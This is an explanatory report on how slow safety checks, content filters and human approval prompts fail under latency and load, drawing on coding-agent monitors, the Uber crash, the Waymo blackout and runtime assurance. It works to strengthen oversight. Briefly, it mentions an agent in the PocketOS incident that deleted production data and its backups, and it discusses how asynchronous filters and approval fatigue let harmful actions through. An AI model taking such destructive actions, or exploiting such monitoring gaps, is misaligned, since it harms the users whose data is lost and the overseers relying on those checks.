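Users may also turn off a check that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests. Those users were avoiding routine requests rather than failed checks, but frequent blocking during outages could also lead users to bypass checks.

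The choice depends on what a mistake in each direction costs. Let *p* be the probability that a request whose check did not finish is harmful. Blocking is better when

*p* × harm from a harmful request > (1 − *p*) × loss from blocking a harmless one.

If *p* is one in 1,000, blocking is worthwhile only when the harm is more than 999 times the loss from blocking. A rude sentence in a chat may not meet that condition. Deleting a production database probably does, because blocking it often means only a short wait and a second attempt.

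*p* should be the share of unfinished checks that involve harmful requests, which can be much higher than the harmful share of all requests. With the figures derived from Leong's test, that share would be nearly a quarter, so blocking would be worthwhile once the harm exceeded about three times the loss. An operator who used the overall share of one in 1,000 would make the wrong choice in many cases.

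OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that agents doing authorized cybersecurity work fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. The agent also needs the reason it cannot proceed, so that it can retry after a timeout without treating a denial as a temporary fault. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether risky actions may run. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex instructs the main agent after a denial not to pursue the same result by a workaround. It reports timeouts separately, with a note that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

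### Text that appears before the verdict

A system can avoid the wait by showing an answer while the check is still running. The amount of text that users see before the verdict is

output speed × check latency.

If a model outputs 80 tokens per second and the check takes 1.5 seconds, 120 tokens, or about 90 words, appear before the check finishes. If heavy traffic lengthens the check to 5 seconds, 400 tokens appear, which is more than many complete answers contain.

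The check also needs enough text to judge. Suppose it examines the answer in blocks of 100 tokens. A harmful sentence at the start of a block stays on the screen while the model finishes the block and the check runs, so up to 220 tokens can appear before the verdict. With a synchronous check on the same blocks, none of them would appear before the verdict, but the user would wait an extra 2.75 seconds (100/80 + 1.5) beyond the model's usual starting delay to see the first words. Smaller blocks would shorten both the exposure and the wait but give the monitor less context for its first verdict.

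By default, Microsoft's service holds back each block of text until the filter has approved it. With the asynchronous option, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, text appears immediately and the filter is guaranteed to send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the forbidden content. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or three seconds of output at 80 tokens per second.

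In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the lyrics to "Hey Jude". The filter detects protected text and stops the answer, but the service has already sent the flagged text, which is nearly 1,000 characters long. Microsoft suggests the faster, asynchronous option for uses such as internal development tools, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It advises applications that use the asynchronous option to remove any forbidden text they have already shown.

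Amazon's Bedrock service also checks text before release by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that in asynchronous mode, text may contain inappropriate material until the scan finishes and the service blocks the rest. This mode also cannot mask sensitive information.

Removing text after it has been shown works best when the harm comes from leaving it on display. An insult in a customer chat does less damage if it disappears after two seconds, although the customer may have read it. Removal does little against someone who asked for forbidden material, such as instructions for a weapon, because that person can save each word as it arrives. Any private information in the text may also have already reached someone who should not have it.

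### Actions that run before the verdict

An asynchronous check is riskier when the output is an action, because removing text from the screen stops more people from reading it there, but an action may be impossible to undo. Reversing a payment requires another action, such as a refund, which the recipient may refuse. Restoring deleted data requires a backup, and the agent in the PocketOS incident erased the backups too. The agent may also keep acting while the check runs. If it acts every half second and the check takes 1.5 seconds, it can take about three more actions before the check finishes.

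According to *Guardrails*, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs checks on the user's input in parallel with the agent by default to reduce latency. By the time a check finds a problem, the agent may already have used tools. Developers can make the checks finish before the agent starts, which OpenAI recommends when safety and cost matter more than latency.

The parallel check is fast enough only if it finishes before the agent's first action. If the model takes 4 seconds to choose that action and the check takes 1.5 seconds, the verdict arrives in time and adds no delay. If the check slows to 5 seconds under load, the action may run a second before the verdict. A developer could prevent this and keep most of the speed by starting both together and holding the first action until the check finishes. The action would then start after the longer of the two times, which in the first case is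 4 seconds, instead of the 5.5 seconds needed to run them in sequence.

An input check cannot evaluate an action the agent has not yet chosen, however early the check finishes. OpenAI's toolkit therefore also lets developers give individual tools their own checks, which run before each use and can reject it. These checks cover tools the developer has defined as functions, but not the built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and controlling a computer, which include some of the easiest ways to delete something. For sensitive actions such as shell commands, OpenAI suggests pausing for approval.

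Synchronous checks add less delay when most actions do not need them. In an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can change. Auto-review checked the other 720 and denied seven. If each review took 5 seconds, the 720 reviews would add one hour, while reviewing all 10,000 actions would add almost 14. However, the reviewer never checks harmful actions that the sandbox permits, and the actions that skip auto mode's classifier have the same problem.

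When an action requires approval, OpenAI's toolkit can save the agent's state and resume the task after the decision, even much later. A payment can therefore wait an hour if nothing else depends on it.

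## Human review under time pressure

When a system pauses for approval, it waits for a person, who is usually the slowest and scarcest monitor available. An operator can start more copies of a classifier within minutes, but hiring and training reviewers takes weeks. The number of reviewers on duty is therefore nearly fixed on any given day, while approval requests arrive in bursts.

### A one-second pause in Tempe

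On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds before the impact from the car's data.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
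|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44.3 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | about 45 mph | The classification keeps changing between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.5 s | 43.8 mph | The software plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 s | 43.2 mph | The software predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause on braking |
| 0.2 s | 40.5 mph | The pause ends, an alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
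| 0.02 s | 39.0 mph | The operator turns the wheel |

Most of the lost time came before the pause, in the 4.4 seconds the software took to get from detecting the pedestrian to recognizing an emergency. The software had two problems that a faster processor would not have fixed. It discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her, and it did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

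Uber's one-second pause applied whenever avoiding a collision required hard braking. It gave the software time to confirm the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over. Uber added it so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently for no reason. At 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), a car covers about 19 m in one second, and when the pause ended, less than 4 m remained before impact.

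The car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the pause began. Stopping within that distance requires a constant deceleration of 19.3²/(2 × 22), or about 8.5 m/s². Uber's software limited deceleration to 7 m/s², but the police found that the car could reach about 9 m/s² on that road. Immediate full braking might therefore have just stopped the car in time, if we ignore the time brakes take to build up force. Removing only the pause would have helped much less, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase, and under that limit the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph. The software was also designed not to brake hard when hard braking could not prevent the crash.

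Uber relied on the operator to cover these gaps, but the software didn't alert her when the pause began. According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a video and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. She looked up about one second before impact, whereas an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

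The braking pause is only a small part of the board's explanation. The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails). It also cited the pedestrian, who crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

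Uber had also removed other safeguards. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's path.

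After the crash, Uber restored the Volvo system, put a second person back in the car and removed the pause. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

### Robotaxis waiting for an answer

When a driverless Waymo taxi is unsure, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who gives advice but does not steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A signal typically takes 150 to 250 ms one way, so a car that waits for minutes is probably waiting for a person rather than the network.

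On December 20, 2025, a fire at a power substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars stood in the street while they waited for a reply.

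The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports 1,593 stoppages in the affected area. A little over 800 Waymo cars entered it between noon and 11 p.m., so some stopped more than once. The stoppages averaged about 2.4 per minute over those 11 hours. If each had needed five minutes of an assistant's time, about 12 assistants could have kept up. The number of stoppages is not the number of requests, and the assistants also served other cities, but the low average suggests that the trouble came from requests arriving together. Waymo told the city's supervisors that its cars handled the early part of the blackout and that the overload built up toward evening.

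A backlog can form quickly. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 per minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute for ten minutes, 600 will be waiting at the end, and the newest will wait more than four minutes.

Stopping to wait is a cautious choice for one car on a quiet street, but many cars stopping at once can block the streets that emergency services need. According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline, which was meant to help clear the cars, also depended on a limited number of people, and the same event overloaded it.

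A driverless car that cannot continue is supposed to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stopped state that keeps the risk of a crash low. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that simply pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not, should not qualify. He also speculates that poor handling of the queue could have worsened the delays, on top of the shortage of assistants. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant might have had to free a particular car before the rest could move.

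Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Waymo said it didn't stop at once because it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely.

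Koopman is right that Waymo could have reduced the demand for assistance by taking cars off the road. But management and software are harder to separate than he suggests, because the software decides how often a car asks for help. Waymo's main remedy was a software change. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark signals don't have to contact an assistant. Waymo also introduced a triage system for operational problems and gave its hotline staff more training.

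Stopping cars from requesting human review removes the backlog, but it also removes the human check when intersections are most disorderly. That is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well without help. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them involved human review.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a human assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were out. There was no crash. The NTSB has not determined the cause, so the incident is not evidence that the assistant was rushed.

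### What regulators asked for in 2026

In April, California adopted rules for driverless cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists response times for answering emergency services, but none for answering the companies' own cars. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, and they have two minutes to direct their cars to leave an emergency zone after officials close it off. They must also report immobilized vehicles, meet training standards for remote staff and prepare a structured safety case.

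Regulators have had trouble getting the figures needed to set a staffing rule. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the state's utilities commission asked Waymo in January how many cars had stalled, and the company declined to answer, citing trade secrets. The count later became public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the senator questioned refused to disclose how often people assist their cars, and that it found no federal standards for remote assistance. Nobody outside a company can calculate whether 70 assistants are enough without the number of requests.

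Waymo cars contributed to gridlock again during the city's Fourth of July celebrations, though the reports don't attribute this to a shortage of assistants. The mayor then asked the state to require proof that driverless fleets can handle large incidents, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A federal bill would require a 24-hour hotline and emergency response plans, according to KQED. In August, the utilities commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and other parts of California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*).

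### Approving a coding agent's commands

When a remote assistant for self-driving cars is overloaded, the cars wait. The user of a coding agent can avoid a backlog by clicking "approve" without reading, so too many requests lead to careless review rather than delay.

Before making auto mode, its two-stage check on an agent's actions, the default in Claude Code, Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. They worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions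 with auto mode's on the same commands.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode wrongly allowed, so letting either check block a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone.

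Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit probably explains some of the drop, but part of it could reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the commands at random, and the testers who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to support a change to it. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers may be more careful with their company's database. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands. The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands, and auto mode missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test. These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all 75 points.

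Anthropic's figures from everyday use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the commands were harmless. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Users may choose manual approval and auto mode for different kinds of work, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of manual approval.

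Research from outside Anthropic also finds that approval prompts often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for them to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. More time would help only if the user thought to open the script.

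A long record of approvals may also mislead the software's developers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that learned from those approvals could start approving actions the user had never really considered.

### How many requests a reviewer can handle

Sending more actions to a person for review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards for the same coding agent, one that asks the user for approval five times and one that asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's user is primed to click "approve", so a malicious action late in the session gets through.

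Anthropic's percentages allow a rough calculation. Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the user has a 17% chance of catching it if it is among the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance if it comes later, the overall chance is (50 × 17% + 250 × 5%)/300, or 7%. Now suppose a filter sends the user only 20 actions and has an 89% chance of including the dangerous one. The chance of catching it rises to 0.89 × 17%, or about 15%. Both figures are low, but users might read more carefully if they knew a filter had already flagged each request.

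Reviewers who get too few requests, and so almost never see a real problem, may stop looking for one. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a machine's failures when it seldom fails. Uber's operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. Organizations that rely on human review need to test whether their reviewers still notice problems.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known bad outputs into the approval stream and measuring how many of them reviewers catch. It also recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and, when requests exceed that limit, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing agents, treats an action as denied if nobody can review it while it is still reversible. That rule works for deleting a database,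 but a car waiting for approval at a dark traffic signal has in effect been denied, and it still blocks the road.

### What people still catch

Human review may be worth keeping because people can notice problems that nobody built a check for. A developer may know that a colleague still needs a file the agent wants to delete, even if nothing in the conversation mentions it. Anthropic's experiment provides little evidence about this ability because it used clearly dangerous commands in an environment the testers did not own. A better test would include harms outside the classifier's rules and use reviewers who know the project.

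Some evidence suggests that people contribute more when they choose what to examine. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may be rejected for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that users do read the plans. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

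The Tempe crash involved a hazard of this kind. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, but its operators regularly encountered them and had practiced with motorized dummies on a closed course. An attentive operator would probably have recognized the danger in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber relied on operators to do this, yet it left one person to watch for hours and gave her an alarm only 0.2 seconds before impact.

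## Safe fallback actions while slower checks run

While Uber's system held off braking for one second, the car kept driving toward the pedestrian at more than 40 mph. A system that has to wait for a slow check can reduce the risk in the meantime by slowing down, holding a payment or working on a copy of a database.

### Runtime assurance

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often use *runtime assurance*, in which a simple, trusted mechanism overrides a complex controller before it can do harm. A controller is the software, or sometimes the person, that decides a machine's next command. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, pioneered the best-known version, the Simplex architecture. Simplex has a complex controller that performs well but nobody has proved safe, a backup controller simple enough to verify, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled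 Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the purpose is to limit what the learned controller may do without having to verify it.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case in which a fallback system took over from a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. The jet's ground-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

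The monitor has to act before the system breaks a safety rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car heading for a wall at 100 mph from two feet away has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore keep the system in states from which the backup can still succeed. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, this means keeping its braking distance shorter than the clear space ahead.

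### When to switch

That condition assumes the backup takes over instantly. If the monitor needs time *L* for its check and the vehicle keeps its speed meanwhile, the vehicle needs clear space of at least

*vL* + *v*²/2*a*.

A robot that moves at 2 m/s, waits 1.5 seconds for a check and then brakes at 1 m/s² travels 3 m during the wait and 2 m while braking, so it needs 5 m to stop. If it has less space, it has to start braking before the check finishes.

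The 5 m figure assumes that the check starts as soon as the hazard appears and that the robot's speed stays constant during the check. Either assumption may fail. If the monitor runs checks one after another, a hazard that appears just after one has started has to wait for the next, so the delay can reach 3 seconds and the robot then needs 8 m to stop. If the complex controller can accelerate at 1 m/s² during a 1.5-second check, the robot will reach 3.5 m/s and need 10.25 m in total. A designer can avoid the second problem by forbidding acceleration until the check finishes.

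Moving more slowly can again make up for a longer delay. With 5 m of clear space, a constant speed and a check that starts at once, the robot can travel at 2 m/s if the check takes 1.5 seconds, but only at about 1.4 m/s if it takes 3 seconds.

For a simple vehicle, engineers can work out the safe states in advance, so the monitor only has to look up the current one. For more complex machines, the monitor may have to simulate the backup maneuver while the machine is running, and the simulation may not finish in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that handles this by storing the last plan that passed the test and following it whenever it cannot find a new one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions designs that use stored safe commands after a timeout. The stored plan is safe only while its assumptions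 hold, so it can become dangerous if a person steps into the planned path.

The monitor must also decide when to hand control back. Switching too often can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the backup to stay in control for a minimum time. Auto GCAS keeps control until the jet is no longer on course to hit the ground.

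### Classifiers that may answer "I don't know"

A system can also guarantee that a check finishes on time by planning for its slowest part. *Optimally ordering IDK classifiers subject to deadlines* (Baruah, Burns and colleagues, 2022) studies cascades in which a classifier can answer "I don't know" (IDK) and pass the case to the next one. The last classifier is slower but always answers.

In one of their examples, a fast classifier takes 5 units of time and answers 60% of cases, and the last one takes 10 units. The average time for the sequence is

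5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9.

This is less than the 10 units the last classifier would take alone, but 40% of cases now take 15. The system can use both classifiers if the deadline is 15 or more. If the deadline is 12, it has to skip the fast one, because an "I don't know" after 5 units would leave only 7 for the last one, which needs 10. In general, the worst-case running times of the classifiers in the sequence must add up to no more than the deadline.

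A little extra time can make a large difference to the average. In another of their examples, three fast classifiers take 1, 2 and 3 units of time and answer 40%, 50% and 90% of cases, respectively. The slower last classifier again takes 10 units.

| Deadline | Running times of the classifiers used, in order | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 11 | 1, 10 | 7 |
| 13 | 3, 10 | 4 |
| 14 | 1, 3, 10 | 3.4 |
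| 16 | 1, 3, 2, 10 | 3.22 |

A lower average frees the processor for other work, but a car still needs enough space for the slowest case.

Planning for the longest running time can rule out a classifier that is nearly always fast enough. Suppose a fast classifier usually takes 3 units but occasionally takes 8, the last classifier takes 10, and the deadline is 15. The rule above excludes the fast classifier because 8 + 10 is more than 15. A scheduler could instead let it run until time 5, then abandon it if it hasn't finished and start the last classifier, which would still finish by 15. In *Scheduling Classifiers for Real-Time Hazard Perception Considering Functional Uncertainty*, Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues (2023) develop this idea for detecting hazards. They calculate a latest time for each preferred classifier to finish, and an "escape set" of classifiers to run if it does not.

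The last classifier in an IDK sequence always gives an answer, which may be wrong, so Abdelzaher and colleagues also limit the share of hazards that the system may miss. Their system reports a hazard if any of the classifiers it runs detects one, so adding classifiers reduces misses but increases false alarms. The size of the reduction depends on whether the classifiers miss the same hazards. If two classifiers each miss 1% of hazards independently, together they miss 0.01%. If the second also misses half of the hazards that the first one misses, together they miss 0.5%. The researchers therefore measure the error rates of every combination instead of assuming independence, which means 4,096 combinations for 12 classifiers.

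Designers also have to choose between a good typical time and a good worst case. *Minimizing Execution Duration in the Presence of Learning-Enabled Components* (Agrawal, Baruah and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of two plans that always reach the required quality. The first takes at most 50 time units. The second takes at most 30 in typical conditions but up to 60 in unusual ones. If the deadline is 55, only the first plan is acceptable, although the second is usually faster.

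### A fast alarm and a slow decision

The robot that needed 5 m to stop kept moving at full speed during the check. If it instead started braking as soon as a fast detector flagged something unusual, it would need only 2 m plus the distance it covers before the detector reacts. After 1.5 seconds of braking, it would still be moving at 0.5 m/s. If the slow check found no danger, the robot could speed up again at the same rate, having lost about 1.1 seconds.

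*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a more flexible version for a delivery drone. A small language model turns a description of each scene into a list of numbers, which a detector compares with lists from earlier, uneventful flights. If the scene is too different, a large language model decides whether the drone should continue or go to a fallback location, such as an open field.

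While the drone waits for the language model to answer, it must remain able to reach every fallback location. Its planner therefore calculates a route to each location and requires all the routes to start with the same commands, which last as long as the model may take to answer. After an alarm, the drone follows these shared commands, usually slowing down, until the answer arrives.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the fallback location that the language model chose. It did so in 23% of scenarios with a planner that prepared fallback routes but ignored the model's delay, and in 15% with one that searched for a route only after the alarm. These results support the design, but the simulation assumed that the language model would answer within 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues timed real models writing out their reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and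 GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 m/s, the drone would travel about 4 m in 1.5 seconds and 47 m in 18.9.

The researchers also flew a real drone with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The drone went to another landing spot when its target was occupied and correctly ignored an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground. They left the handling of missed model time limits to future work. One solution would be to choose a default in advance, such as hovering in a holding area, and make the shared route lead there.

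Waiting for the model to reason can be worthwhile. On written descriptions of unusual flight situations, GPT-4 recognized 89% of the dangerous ones when it reasoned first and 65% when it answered immediately. Reasoning also raised the false alarm rate from 6% to 10%. The planner guarantees only that the drone can reach the location the model chooses, so a wrong choice can still cause a crash.

A faster decision model, such as Jev, could shorten the wait, because it chooses from a fixed list of options and a drone's fallback locations form such a list. But Wang and colleagues tested Jev on exam questions, so their results are weak evidence of how well it would judge a hazard.

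Robots can also act while they compute their next movements. Suppose a learned controller produces one second of movements at a time and needs 0.3 seconds to compute the next set. If it starts computing 0.3 seconds before the current set ends, the robot never pauses. However, each set relies on an image that is 0.3 seconds old when the movements begin and 1.3 seconds old when they end, so the robot still needs a fast check that can interrupt the movements.

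### Holding, staging and undoing an agent's actions

A software agent can usually stop without falling or crashing into anything, so a safe fallback is easier to find. The simplest is a synchronous check, which holds each action until the check finishes but lets the agent prepare later steps in the meantime. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step takes the agent 4 seconds to work out and a monitor 1.5 seconds to check. The task takes 550 seconds if the agent is idle during each check, but about 402 seconds if it works on the next step.

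To work ahead in this way, the agent needs somewhere to act without affecting anything real. With staging, it can edit a copy of the code or database, and the system can apply the changes once they pass the checks. Staging also lets a monitor judge the combined result of many small steps, some of which may look harmless separately. But the original may change while the agent works on the copy, so the system has to compare the two before it applies anything. Working on a copy also doesn't prevent effects on the outside world, such as an email to a customer.

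Other actions can run before the check finishes if the operator can reverse them in time. The condition resembles the one for braking:

time during which the action can be undone > check latency + time needed to undo it.

An email service that holds each message for 30 seconds can block a bad message if the check takes 10 seconds. If heavy traffic lengthens the check to 40 seconds, the message goes out before the check finishes unless the service extends the hold. Similarly, a system can move files to a recycle bin for 30 days instead of erasing them at once, which leaves enough time even for a slow human review.

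The means of undoing an action serves as the backup controller, so it has to be at least as trustworthy as one would need to be. The agent in the PocketOS incident had permission to delete backups. Operators should keep backups where the agent has no such permission, and should test that restoring them works.

Undoing one action may mean undoing everything that depended on it. An agent that acts every half second takes about 20 more actions during a ten-second check. If it used a wrong price to fill in 20 orders in that time, correcting the price does not correct the orders. Limiting the number of unchecked actions limits how much may have to be undone. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, cannot be undone, so the check has to finish before the agent takes them.

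### When stopping is not safe

A fallback needs a state the system can stay in. A warehouse robot can stand still. An airplane cannot stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues explain that it can fly in a safe circle, and that a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. An airplane can circle only until its fuel runs low, so circling gives a slow check limited extra time.

A car in a lane of moving traffic may have no safe fallback state nearby. If it stops on a highway, a driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 m to stop. If the car has stopped just past a bend, the driver may not see it from that far away. Even on slower streets, stopped cars can block emergency vehicles, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout.

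Pulling onto the shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but it takes longer and needs more of the car's software to be working. A car that slows from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² needs ten seconds and 150 m to stop. It has to detect the shoulder and the surrounding traffic throughout that time, so it cannot rely on this fallback if its perception has failed. The monitor has to start the maneuver while the car can still complete it.

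A fallback action that is normally safe can be dangerous at the wrong moment. For example, Auto GCAS must not pull up during landing or aerial refueling. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one. It should either finish the transfer or return to the last complete copy, and the operator has to prepare both options before the transfer starts.

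### What caution costs

A backup that takes over too often makes a system less useful, and people may turn the backup off. The designers of Auto GCAS gave avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way higher priority than preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew toward the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

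The drone's detector would have trouble meeting that standard. In tests, Sinha and colleagues set its threshold so that it flagged about 5% of ordinary scenes. At ten scenes per second, that would average one false alarm every two seconds if the scenes were independent. The alarms would come in clusters because successive scenes are similar, but the drone could still spend much of its time slowing down unnecessarily.

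*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) examines the drawbacks of a cautious fallback in a driving simulator. An earlier version of Simplex for perception stops the car when a simple laser-based detector finds a nearby obstacle that the learned software has missed. The researchers made the learned software ignore an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car without this safeguard hit it in all ten runs, and the protected car never did. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the unprotected car completed all ten runs safely, but the protected car completed only one.

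The new design also uses the learned software's estimate of where the lanes are. For an obstacle in the next lane, it usually releases the accelerator instead of braking hard. With this design, the car completed seven of the ten runs. These took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected car. The simulation ended a run whenever the car stopped completely, so the completion rates overstate how often the protection would keep a car from finishing if it could drive on after stopping.

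The improvement depends on correct lane estimates, since a wrong estimate could make the car treat an obstacle in its own lane as harmless. The safety guarantee also holds only for stationary obstacles, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

In another simulator, Bansal and colleagues had the safety software alert the planner to an obstacle in the car's lane before taking over. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner changed lanes early enough to get around the obstacle. In the other ten, it did not react in time to avoid an emergency stop.

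## Response time and oversight cost in a safety case

A drone that waits for a language model is safe only if the answer arrives within the time its designers allowed. Its operator has to show that answers meet this limit with real traffic and hardware. The usual way to do this in safety engineering is to write a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case covers only "a given application in a given environment", in the words of a UK Ministry of Defence standard that Google DeepMind quotes in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method's formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

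A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the monitor finishes checking every command before the command runs". *Evidence* can be a test result, a log or a design document. The *argument* is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

Suppose a log shows that 10,000 checks all finished within two seconds in a test. To conclude that checks will finish as quickly in deployment, the safety case also needs evidence that the test used the same servers, equally long inputs, and traffic as heavy as in the busiest hour. Even an accurate log would not support that conclusion if the test ran at night on an idle server.

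Feakins and colleagues find this gap in a published framework for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The framework gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument linking the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which divides a top-level goal into smaller goals until each one is supported by evidence. A missing step is easier to notice in such a diagram than in a long report.

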